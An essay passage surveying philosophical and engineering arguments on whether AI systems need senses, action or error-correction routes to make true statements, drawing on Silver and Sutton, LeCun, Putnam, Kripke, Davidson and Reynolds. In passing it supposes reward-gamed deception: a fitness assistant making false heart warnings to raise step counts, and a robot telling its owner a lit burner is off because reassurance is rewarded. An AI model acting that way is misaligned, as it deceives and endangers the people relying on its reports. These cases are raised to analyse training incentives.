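The engineers' version of this argument is mostly about correcting mistakes. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human players at Go. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems have to move beyond human data, because a system that learns only from people's writing and ratings can't correct their mistakes.

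Silver and Sutton object that people usually give ratings before any consequences have appeared. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging the cake. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tastes, the reward is what they call "grounded", meaning that it comes from the environment. People can still be involved, but as part of the world that the action affects.

In the passage most relevant to truth, Silver and Sutton imagine agents trained on the expert answers of earlier periods. An agent trained 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. The experts of each period would have marked the answer correct. People got past these theories by experimenting, and Silver and Sutton think an agent that can't experiment will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". This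 is a real limit on learning from text, but it affects only statements that nearly everyone gets wrong. Most of the false statements that trouble users today, such as an invented birthday, contradict existing records.

One of Silver and Sutton's own examples also suggests that senses are optional. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics, started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs. It had no camera or body. Its environment was the proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so AlphaProof was rewarded only for correct proofs.

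Silver and Sutton list accuracy among the signals an agent could learn from, alongside profit, sales and "likes". But a reward can encourage false statements even when a sensor measures it perfectly. A fitness assistant rewarded for the number of steps its user takes, as counted by a wristband, might learn that a frightening and false remark about the user's heart produces more steps than the truth does. Silver and Sutton propose that users' satisfaction should help to adjust the reward. That might catch this case, but it would also make the reward depend on human approval again, and people tend to prefer answers they want to hear.

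Sutton's best-known objection to language models dates from a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "There's no ground truth in large language models," he said, because they don't predict what will happen in the world and then see whether it does. He gave the example of a chatbot, which he said makes no prediction about what the user will say next. Patel replied that a chatbot will give one if asked.

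Sutton's remark is too strong if taken literally, because pretraining does check every prediction against a fact, though only a fact about what someone wrote next. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* also argued that a system trained only to predict, without reward, still has to compress its data and still learns a model of the world. Whether text contains enough information about the world for this to work is a separate question.

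In 2026 Sutton put more weight on what happens after training. He has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, and they explain their plans in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton says a language model's knowledge stays correct because people "made sure it was correct and then they freeze it after that". He wants a mind that maintains its own knowledge, because of what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge is a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

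Javed compares this with people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. A frozen model can't revise itself that deeply. But Javed accepts that new material in a model's input changes how it responds. For a question like whether the stove is on, the model only needs a fresh reading in its input. Lasting learning would matter more for a mistake the model makes every day, such as misjudging how long this particular plate stays hot.

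Silver seems more hopeful about simulation than Sutton. He has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup*). He told WIRED in April 2026 that the next major advance would come from systems that learn through action, trial and error, and simulated experience, according to rustj's *The Shape of the Ask*. Sutton says of the world that "any simulation of it is microscopic", though he and Javed make an exception for simulators that an agent learns from its own experience, since the agent can correct those when they turn out to be wrong. For truthfulness, Sutton's worry seems right, because an agent that practises in an engineer's simulated kitchen learns what is true in that simulation, including any errors the engineer made in modelling the stove.

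### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta in 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, to build what he calls world models. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes a world model as causal: "state, action, next state". The model predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action the system might take. The system can then search for actions that lead to a desired result.

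Others use the term "world model" differently. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li says that world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", such as how light falls on a surface. A system could learn much of that by watching, but it would need a model of LeCun's kind to answer the owner's question about the fan.

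In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun said that today's AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and that almost none of the agents companies are now building can predict the outcome of their own actions. In Seoul in October, he acknowledged that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where he thinks sequences are more predictable, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He contrasted this with driving, which a teenager picks up in a few hours of practice.

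LeCun also compares the amount of data that language models and children receive, as IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or about 115 terabytes in total. LeCun rounds both figures to 100 terabytes and concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

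Bytes are a very poor measure of information about the world. By the same conversion, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in the equivalent of 2.4 billion words. Children who are blind from birth receive almost nothing through the optic nerve, yet they grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. They must learn much of what they know through touch and hearing.

*Learning Abstractions* makes a better argument, about questions that nobody prepared for. Developers pay experts to write example answers, but people can ask an endless variety of questions, and outside the range that the experts covered, LeCun says, "you get nonsense". A system with a world model could work out an answer it had never seen. If asked what will happen to a plastic bowl on a lit burner, it could simulate the situation and report the result. This would improve accuracy, but only on questions about how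 things behave.

LeCun's design for such systems, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract representation of the next video frame rather than every pixel, because most of the detail is unpredictable. One network turns each frame into a representation, and another predicts the next representation from the current one. The main danger is "collapse", in which the first network gives the same output for every frame. The second can then predict that output perfectly, but the system has learned nothing, like the program that answers "off" to every question about a stove. Good predictions show that a system tracks the world only if its representations also change when the world does.

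In *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...*, Cadot (2026) reports on a study, released on 29 October, in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero argue that a small model trained on good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That would be progress toward accurate beliefs. But a JEPA predicts representations and doesn't produce sentences, so it would need a language system to tell anyone what it has learned, and that system might report it badly.

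One of LeCun's examples counts against the strongest claim for action. To illustrate finding the right abstraction, he describes how the planets' apparent backward motion became easy to explain once people placed the Sun at the centre. This may be the most famous causal discovery in science, and people made it without acting on the planets.

### Useful percepts and true ones

All these arguments assume that an agent's picture of the world gets more accurate when it acts and learns from the results. The psychologist Donald Hoffman denies this. He thinks evolution shaped our senses to be useful rather than accurate, like the icons on a computer screen, which don't resemble what lies behind them. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), by Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and three colleagues, defends the claim mathematically.

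The theorem compares two strategies for choosing between options based on a signal from each. An agent using the "truth" strategy infers the most likely state of the world behind each signal, then picks the option whose most likely state has the higher payoff. An agent using the "fitness-only" strategy picks the option with the higher average payoff over all the states that could have produced its signal. Suppose an animal can drink from a stream or a spring. Judging by its appearance, the stream has a 60% chance of being clean, worth 10, and a 40% chance of being foul, worth 0. The spring is certain to be worth 8. With the truth strategy, the animal assumes the stream is clean and chooses it, since 10 is more than 8. With the fitness-only strategy, it compares the averages, 6 and 8, and chooses the spring.

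Across all possible payoffs and starting probabilities, the chance that the fitness-only strategy strictly dominates is at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1),

where |X| is the number of different signals the animal can receive. With 10 signals this is 78%, and with 100 it is 98%. In an evolving population, animals that use the dominant strategy drive the others to extinction.

The animal that loses in Hoffman's theorem sees the "truth" only in the sense that it keeps its best guess and discards the rest of its information. An animal that accurately represented a 60% chance of clean water could work out the average score and choose the spring, and the fitness-only calculation uses exactly those probabilities. So the theorem gives no reason to think that calibrated beliefs lose. Hoffman could answer that evolution needs to build in only the final scores, "stream 6, spring 8", and can leave out any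 representation of water. He would be right, and this should worry anyone who hopes that rewarding an agent for its results will make its beliefs true.

The theorem is less worrying for an agent with many different tasks, because the proof assumes a single set of payoffs. It also treats every conceivable set as equally relevant. Marlene Berke and colleagues (2022) ran evolutionary simulations in which the same percepts had to serve several unrelated goals, and accurate perception did better as the number of goals increased. For example, if an agent uses sticks as both firewood and weapons, a score for how well a stick burns won't help in a fight, but knowing its length and weight is useful for both. A robot with one job could manage with Hoffman's scores, but a general household assistant would benefit more from perceiving things accurately.

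Philosophers have a related argument that successful action generally needs true belief. It goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and J. T. Whyte developed it in 1990 into a theory of what makes beliefs true. If someone wants the stove off and turns the left knob, believing that it controls the burner, the action succeeds only if the knob does control the burner. In some cases, though, a false belief also leads to success. Harnad's castaway would be safe from poisoning if she falsely believed that every mushroom on the island was toxic, but she would starve, because mushrooms are the only food there. As with Berke's sticks, a false belief can serve one purpose well and is likely to fail when the purpose changes.

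The argument applies to the beliefs an agent acts on, but not to what the agent says. To put a pan on the right burner, a robot needs roughly accurate beliefs about the stove. Its report to the owner is a separate action with its own reward, and if the owner rewards reassurance, "everything is off" may earn that reward while the burner is lit. Accurate beliefs would even help the robot choose a lie that the owner won't notice. For training to push the report toward accuracy too, someone has to check it against the stove, and the result has to count in the robot's training.

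## The case that text already connects a model to the world

Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any. They learned the word from others, but as *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out, they are still talking about uranium. Philosophers called externalists think that what a word refers to commonly depends in part on facts outside the speaker's head, such as where the word came from and how other people use it. If they are right, a text-only model may be able to refer to stoves without having sensed one, because the people who wrote its training text had sensed them.

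### Speakers who know very little

Hilary Putnam made the best-known case for externalism in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a chemical that looks and tastes the same as H2O. An English speaker from before modern chemistry and her double on Twin Earth would have the same beliefs about what they call "water", and neither could tell the two liquids apart. But her word refers to H2O and her double's refers to XYZ, because those are the liquids their communities have used the word for. So the speakers' beliefs don't determine what they are talking about.

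In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that when chemists worked out the formula for water, they discovered what it was made of and did not change the meaning of the word "water".

Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Parents name a baby and mention the child to friends, who pass the name on to people who will never meet the child. Someone at the end of this chain can still use the name to refer to that person, even if she has forgotten where she heard it and everything she believes about the person is wrong.

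Speakers can also rely on living experts. Putnam's example is someone who can't tell elms from beeches. If she points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must already refer to beeches. It does so partly because she uses it for whatever tree experts use it for. Tyler Burge extended this point from words to thoughts in 1979. In his example, a man with arthritis in several joints comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge concludes that the man had a false belief about arthritis, rather than a true belief about some broader ailment that he called "arthritis".

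### Luke, the ants and Izzy

Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to language models by comparing two ways the same sentence might appear. At a picnic, ants crawling through the sand happen to leave a pattern that reads "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke's message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but the ants' pattern isn't false, because the ants haven't said anything.

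Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, although Luke has read only one sentence about Peano and that sentence was wrong. He has no experience of Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. He may even be wrong that people called Peano by that name during Peano's lifetime. The message is connected to Peano because Luke got the name from a community of speakers whose use of it goes back to Peano.

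Suppose a language model trains on the sentence Luke read and then writes it. Luke referred to Peano because of the history of the name, and the name in the model's training text has the same history. The model would be more like the ants if Luke's success had depended on his knowledge or experience. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that training text is more than form, because people have already used its words to refer to things. Those past uses can determine what the words refer to even if the model has no access to those things. This is their reply to Bender and Koller's octopus, which was supposed to show that nobody can get from the form of language to its meaning.

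"Do Language Models' Words Refer?" does not claim to prove that they do. It says that depends on whether a model belongs to the community of speakers in the relevant sense, and it leaves that question open. It does reject some reasons for excluding models. For example, using "elm" properly may require being ready to infer that an elm is a tree. That requirement wouldn't rule out language models, because connections between words are what they are best placed to learn.

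Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it, and one day sends the message "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy has joined our speech community and that he can refer to Peano if he writes about him. Izzy's case makes it hard to insist that reference requires seeing or touching things. It is less helpful for deciding whether models refer, because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and a critic may think his messages mean something because of his wants and intentions.

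### Does borrowing a word take an intention?

In Kripke's chains of communication, whoever receives a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker she got it from. Kripke wrote that he would not meet this condition if he heard the name "Napoleon" and decided to give it to his pet aardvark. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't meet it.

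Hattiangadi and Schoubye first try to show that intentions affect meaning even when everything else favors a different interpretation. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to mean that. Yet most people would judge that what she said was false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that the meaning of all words depends on intentions in some such way, since any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language. The intention doesn't have to be conscious. It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal and that this concept leads her to say "bat".

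They give three reasons for thinking that a model lacks even this:

- **Tokens:** the software that prepares text for a model splits it up according to which characters often occur together, and "bat" gets the same code whether it means the animal or the sports equipment.
- **Other data:** the same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing inside it marks its numbers as standing for words.
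- **Training:** developers train the model to predict tokens, so if it has any beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to follow which.

The argument from tokens is weak. "Bat" has a single code only at the start. The model then adjusts its representation to fit the surrounding words, so "bat" in a sentence about caves ends up with different numbers from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. The argument from other data would also apply to people, since no neuron is labelled as dealing with language. The argument from training is better, but it assumes that a system can't acquire beliefs about trains or bats in order to predict text about them. Whether models do so is partly an empirical question.

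Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this kind of objection. They accept that a speaker may need some intention to use words as her community does, but they think this intention must require very little, since small children refer to things without being able to say anything sensible about reference. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

Other philosophers drop Kripke's condition or look for the intention elsewhere. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) argues that theories of reference have been too centred on humans. Hattiangadi and Schoubye report Cappelen and Dever's proposal as saying that a system can refer to the main causal source of the information it received in training. They object that a model might then refer to a famous boxer whenever it wrote "Muhammad", even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*,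 defends a version of Kripke's chains for models. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this version needlessly controversial. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer?*, thinks that models stand outside human chains of communication, but that the intentions behind their design can give their outputs meaning.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to photocopiers. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* means what Rachel Carson's book means, even though the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the copy keeps its meaning only because the copier doesn't change the text, whereas a model writes new sentences. They add that if a community wrote the same strings as we do but meant something wildly different by them, a model trained on those strings would be the same. This is true, but it isn't a problem for externalists, because Putnam's two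 speakers also have the same beliefs about "water" and still refer to different liquids.

*Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag, 2025) raises a more damaging objection. Every sample of water that people have pointed to and named also contained oxygen. The history of the word "water" therefore leads back to oxygen as well as to H2O, but "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. History can explain why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, which was never present, but something else must rule out oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't obviously help, because they also use "water" for impure samples when they want a warm bath for a reaction. Ostertag accepts that models could in principle refer if they had the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

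This dispute matters less for accuracy than its participants' conclusions suggest. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that people can learn from a model's outputs. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model writes that bats can, she will read "bat" as the animal and gain a true belief. They call the meaning she reads into the answer "ersatz meaning", because she supplies it by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. An evaluator can also read each answer this way, as ordinary English, and mark it true or false.

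### Five kinds of grounding

Part of the disagreement about whether models need senses arises because researchers use "grounding" for different relations. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five. Applied to the word "stove", they look like this:

| Kind of grounding | What the word connects to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing itself | Actual stoves |
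| Sensorimotor | Sensory and motor representations in the same system | The look of a flame, the feel of turning a knob |
| Relational | Other words | "Cooker", "burner", "kitchen" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of the word | Two people agreeing whether "the stove" includes the oven |
| Epistemic | Stored information | An entry in a database of appliances |

Only referential grounding connects the word "stove" to actual stoves. The other kinds connect one representation to another, without explaining how the second comes to be about anything. The paper applies this objection even to Harnad's remedy, which bases word meanings on internal copies of sensory input. If "stove" gets its meaning from an inner picture of a stove, we still need to explain what makes that picture a picture of stoves.

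To illustrate the point, they imagine an implant called a sensorigraph that records everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do from birth. Engineers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect "stove" to sights, sounds and movements about as richly as a person does. But it would learn by predicting recordings, much as a language model learns by predicting text, and would never interact with a stove. The authors accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but they regard this as a difference of degree.

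They draw two conditions for a representation to refer from philosophical theories of how mental states come to be about things. One is that the state carries information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. The other is that selection or learning has given the state the function of carrying that information. Without such a function, a state can't be wrong. Smoke has none, so it can't be wrong about fire, but a brain cell that evolved to detect edges makes an error when it fires and there is no edge.

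A text-only model can meet the condition about information through other people. Stoves affect cooks, cooks write about stoves, and the model learns from what they write. Pretraining doesn't obviously meet the condition about history, because it rewards the model only for predicting words. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore turn to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training in which people rank a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Developers often tell these people to prefer truthful answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model the job of describing the world correctly, so a false answer is a failure by the model's own standard. They suggest more tentatively that worked examples in a prompt can do the same temporarily, as when a user shows a model how several colour names match numerical colour codes and asks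 it to match another.

On this account, neither images nor a body is necessary, since a text-only model can meet both conditions. Neither is sufficient either:

- **Images:** CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions. Its training rewarded correct pairings and never asked whether a caption was true.
- **A body:** in SayCan, a robot system, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for the robot to carry out. The robot's successes and failures had no effect on the language model's training.

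They contrast SayCan with an agent in a simulated room that looked at unfamiliar objects, was told their invented names, such as "dax", and then earned rewards for picking up the right ones. They have little doubt that this agent's "dax" refers to the simulated object, because its success in picking up the object shaped how it used the word.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim about human feedback. Raters reward answers they believe to be true. If they all believe the myth that searing a steak seals in the juices, a model that repeats it gets the reward. Whether the model has failed depends on whether its job is to describe steaks correctly or to write what raters accept, and the history of rewards fits both interpretations. The developers' instructions mention truth, which favours the first interpretation, the one the argument relies on, but the training procedure doesn't include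 checking answers against real steaks.

Some later work accepts much of this account but finds it incomplete. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that text can pass on reference, but points out that a chain of past uses doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee thinks training has to turn the many relations people have expressed about each city into stable patterns of numbers. Those patterns matter more for accuracy than the chain does, because a model that confused the two cities would give bad directions even if the name "Paris" had been passed down correctly.

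### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers argues against the thesis that a being must have had senses at some time to be able to think. His counterexample is a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had any senses, including a sense of its own body, and has no mental images.

In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a man whom God creates fully grown and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm his own existence. Chalmers notes that the floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, since he has senses but isn't using them. He suggests starting with something simpler, such as an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic and eventually proves that there are infinitely many primes.

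Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless something shows otherwise. He considers two reasons to think it impossible. Some psychologists hold that all concepts are partly sensory, but he thinks the evidence supports this only for some concepts. "Red" is plausibly one of them, but "two" is not. He treats externalism the same way. Putnam gave good reasons to think nobody can have the concept of water without some connection to water, but those reasons don't apply to "two plus two is four". Philosophers who distrust the step from conceivable to possible will not be persuaded, and Chalmers describes his case as a brisk overview rather than a decisive argument.

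A pure thinker, which has no senses, could think about mathematics, about itself, and about whether something outside it causes its thoughts. It arguably couldn't think about Barack Obama, since nothing would connect it to him. Chalmers adds a text channel and calls this being a "pure thinker/talker". If it reads that Obama comes from Hawaii and was president from 2009 to 2017, it can start to think about him, as people do when they read about a stranger in a newspaper. Two identical such beings, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, would refer to different liquids when they wrote "water". Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses wouldn't be what stops language models from thinking, not that today's models think.

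He concedes, though, that a thinker without senses can't fully have concepts such as red, painful and loud, or concepts of bodily actions such as walking and dancing. It can't know how to ride a bicycle, and it may not fully grasp space as we perceive it. It could use the word "red" knowledgeably by deferring to people who see colours, but its understanding would be partial.

Partial understanding is often enough for a true statement. A woman who has been blind from birth can correctly tell you that ripe tomatoes are usually red, but she can't look at the tomato in your hand and say whether it is ripe. A text-only model is in the same position because it can't perceive the tomato.

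### Reference without accuracy

Luke refers to Peano, even though his one substantial belief about Peano is false. Externalists made reference easy by separating it from what the speaker believes, so referring to something is no evidence that a speaker is right about it. But a speaker can't be wrong about something without referring to it. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three false dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, it was wrong about Kalai only if "Kalai", as the model used it, referred to him.

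Coelho Mollo and Millière say that accuracy is irrelevant to their argument. They point out that a prey animal may often mistake a harmless noise for a predator, since a false alarm does little damage and missing a real predator may be fatal. Its alarm still represents predators, even though it is often false. By the same reasoning, a model could refer to things and still be wrong about them most of the time, and its ability to refer would not correct the errors.

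### Davidson on why most beliefs must be true

Donald Davidson thought that the causes of our beliefs guarantee more than reference. His argument begins with an interpreter trying to understand people whose language she doesn't know. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes her task as working out their beliefs, desires and meanings from their behaviour alone. This is hard because what a speaker says depends on both what he believes and what his words mean. If a man says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, he may be saying that it is raining, or he may be saying that the sun is shining and be wrong every time.

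Nobody would take the second interpretation seriously, and Davidson thought this was more than a matter of convenience. The interpreter can't begin unless she assumes that the speaker is right about most things, an assumption that philosophers call the principle of charity. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), he argued that it reflects the nature of belief. In outline:

1. In the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it.
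2. So a person's simplest beliefs are mostly true.
3. Other beliefs get their content from their connections to the simple ones.
4. So nobody can be wrong about most things, though any particular belief may be false.

If this applied to language models, a model that had beliefs would have mostly true ones, with or without a camera.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) makes more modest use of the principle of charity, proposing accuracy as one of the tests that a model's internal states should pass before researchers call them beliefs. It also warns that people control a model's evidence through its training data and prompts, and could in principle trick it into having terrible beliefs. This is hard to do to a person, who can observe the world directly.

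Davidson's argument also depends on what the interpreter can observe. According to *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019), she needs access to the outside events that make the speaker's statements true. For example, she sees rain when the speaker says "Es regnet". An interpreter of a text-only model has no such event to observe, because rain outside the data centre never causes the model to write anything. The nearest cause of the model's sentence is the prompt, and a more distant cause is its training. Applying step 1 requires deciding which of these causes fixes the content, and the resulting interpretation depends heavily on that choice.

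| Cause that fixes the content | What the model's beliefs would be about | Would they be mostly true? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences of words in the training text | Which words follow which | Yes, if pretraining went well |
| The raters' preferences | What raters will approve of | Largely, for questions like those in training |
| The things that people wrote about | Stoves, Paris, Peano | Only as far as the text is accurate |

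The first two rows reach Davidson's result too easily. A model may be right about how sentences tend to continue, for example that a date is likely to come after "My birthday is", and still give the wrong date to a user who wants to know Kalai's birthday.

Only the last row matters for truthfulness, and there the guarantee has to come indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text. If Davidson is right, most of their beliefs were true. But they also wrote novels, jokes, advertisements and lies, and they seldom recorded the simple beliefs that Davidson's argument best supports, such as that the floor is still there. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting all of this text, whether or not the writers believed it. So even if most human beliefs are true, it doesn't follow that most sentences in the training text are true, and still less that a model's answers are.

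Charitable interpretation can also make a model's beliefs true without helping the person who reads its answers. Suppose everything a model has read about Peano comes from a prankster's encyclopedia that gives him Gödel's life, so that he was born in Brünn in 1906, proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and died in Princeton. An interpreter who wants to make the model mostly right could decide that by "Peano" it means Gödel. An interpreter who follows Kripke will say that the model means Peano and is wrong about him on every point. A student who asks the model where Peano was born gets a false answer either way, because she takes the name in its ordinary sense. Truthfulness depends on what statements mean in the language the speaker and audience share, so a private reinterpretation can't improve it.

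Even where the argument works, it applies only to a model's beliefs taken as a whole. A model could be right about rain, cups, capital cities and thousands of other ordinary matters, as Davidson's conclusion would require, and still get most obscure birthdays wrong, though people are more likely to ask about the birthdays than about the ordinary matters.

Davidson's first step does give advocates of sensors some support. If a camera is pointed at a stove, and a lit burner regularly causes the system to register "on", the system has a state of the simple kind he had in mind, and nobody needs to trace its content through other people's writing. On his argument, a state that regularly responds to the flame is about the flame and is usually right, but it doesn't follow that adding a camera will produce such a state.

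### The brain in the vat

Externalism can also count against a system that lacks contact with the world. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagined brains that have always been in a vat, where a computer feeds them the experiences of an ordinary life. The machinery came about by chance, and there has never been anyone outside. Putnam argued that when one of these brains seems to see a tree and thinks the word "tree", the word doesn't refer to trees, because nothing has ever connected it to one. At most, it refers to something in the simulation or in the computer's signals. The brain's experience is exactly like ours, so the case is a problem for the view that rich sensory input gives words their meaning.

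A text-only model has much poorer input than the brain, but a better connection to trees, since people who had seen trees wrote its training text. In this respect it is more like Izzy. But in the same chapter, Putnam denied that a machine that converses in text and has no sense organs refers to apples when it talks about them. He accepted that the machine has some connection to apples through the people who built it, but he thought this was too weak, because the machine would go on talking about apples just as before if they all disappeared.

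Putnam's observation is open to question as an argument about reference. We can still refer to Peano, who died in 1932. A trained model also has a closer connection to apples than a machine that depends only on its builders' knowledge, because its training text would have been different if apples had never existed. But the observation does describe a limit on truth-tracking. Without access to current news, a model will go on recommending a restaurant that burned down after its training data ended.

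## The case that error correction and training incentives matter more than grounding

A model that keeps recommending a burned-down restaurant is still referring to that restaurant, but it has no way to learn about the fire. Reynolds generalizes from this kind of failure. He thinks that what a system's words refer to and whether it can correct its mistakes are separate questions, and that we learn little about which mistakes it can catch by answering the first. Kalai and colleagues add that developers reward models for guessing. If both are right, a camera helps only where it lets a system correct something, and the system may keep guessing about everything the camera can't see.

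### Words that refer and errors that stay

Reynolds accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a language model's words can refer. He assesses an "arrangement", meaning the model and any records, tools, sensors and human reviewers used for a particular task. An output is "answerable" to a fact if a mismatch between them could affect what the arrangement produces, or lead it to correct or withdraw the output later. The arrangement has "corrective control" if it can detect and repair a new mismatch.

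Bender and Koller's octopus and Mandelkern and Linzen's Izzy support opposite views about whether text can give words meaning, but both depend on a text line. Reynolds notes that information missing from the messages can't correct them. If a storm flattens the islanders' huts and nobody types a message about it, the octopus will keep writing as if the huts were standing, and Izzy would do the same in its position.

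A text-only model can still be right about a great deal, because it inherits corrections that people made before its training. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. For example, when chemists find a wrong boiling point in a table, measure it again and fix the table, a model trained on the corrected table benefits. But this only works if the people making the corrections were checking against the facts. Propagandists also revise their drafts to suit the party line or the audience, and a model can inherit those revisions too.

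Models can inherit a lot of knowledge about the world from text. Reynolds discusses Othello-GPT, a model trained on sequences of moves to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed. Othello is an unusually favourable case, though, because the list of moves determines where every piece is, whereas text written last year can't establish whether a particular stove is on tonight.

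To correct its errors after release, a system needs a way for them to be caught while it is in use, which gives it what Reynolds calls live answerability. Training against an automatic checker doesn't provide this. The checker catches errors during training, and the model changes in response. After release, the model keeps what it learned but no longer has the checker, so a model that learned arithmetic this way still can't tell whether today's sales figure is right. A user's correction in a chat can change the answers for the rest of that conversation, but the next user gets the old mistake unless the software stores the correction and loads it again.

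### Five conditions for correcting an error

Suppose a thermometer has a monitor that compares it with a separate standard. The thermometer drifts, the monitor raises a correct alert, and the staff ignore it, as they ignore every alert. Reynolds uses this case to separate five conditions for corrective control:

- **Target access:** changes in the thing itself reach the arrangement. The thermometer responds to the temperature.
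- **Detectability:** the arrangement can register a mismatch against some standard. The monitor does this.
- **Independent checking:** the check doesn't simply repeat the original error. The standard hasn't drifted along with the thermometer.
- **Attribution:** the signal is specific enough to guide a response. The alert concerns this thermometer's drift.
- **Uptake:** the arrangement can make a change for the better in time. This is missing, because nothing connects the alert to what anyone does.

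Reynolds counts the staff as part of the arrangement, so the arrangement can't correct itself, however good the monitor is. The conditions also have to hold along one connected path, so a camera in the kitchen and a careful reviewer don't produce a correction if the reviewer never sees the camera's pictures.

A camera mainly gives an AI system access to what it is describing. A household robot that detects a lit burner and reports that everything is off has that access but fails to use what it detects. Language models can fail in a similar way without sensors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests for this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own answer has the knowledge it needs but isn't using it.

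Independence is the hardest condition to judge, because a checker can be accurate and still miss many of the model's errors. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and two checkers each get 10 wrong. If the model also makes all 10 of the first checker's errors, that checker catches only 10 of the model's 20 mistakes. If the second shares only two errors with the model, it catches 18, though it also disputes eight correct answers. Reynolds therefore proposes measuring what share of the model's errors a checker repeats and how often it disputes correct answers. A camera above the stove would probably do well on the first measure, since its mistakes come from steam and glare rather than from human writing.

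### What each addition should fix

If different errors come from different missing routes, then each addition to a model should help with some tasks and leave others much as they were. Reynolds's main predictions are roughly these:

| Addition | Where it should help | Where errors should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling several answers and keeping the one they agree on | Inconsistent reasoning | Facts that the model gets wrong consistently |
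| Human ratings in training | Conversational manner, and truth where raters can check | Claims that raters can't check |
| Retrieval of documents | Recent or well-documented facts | Questions that need an observation or an experiment |
| Calculators and code execution | Calculations, and programs that come with good tests | Wrong choice of tool, stale data, tests that miss the point |
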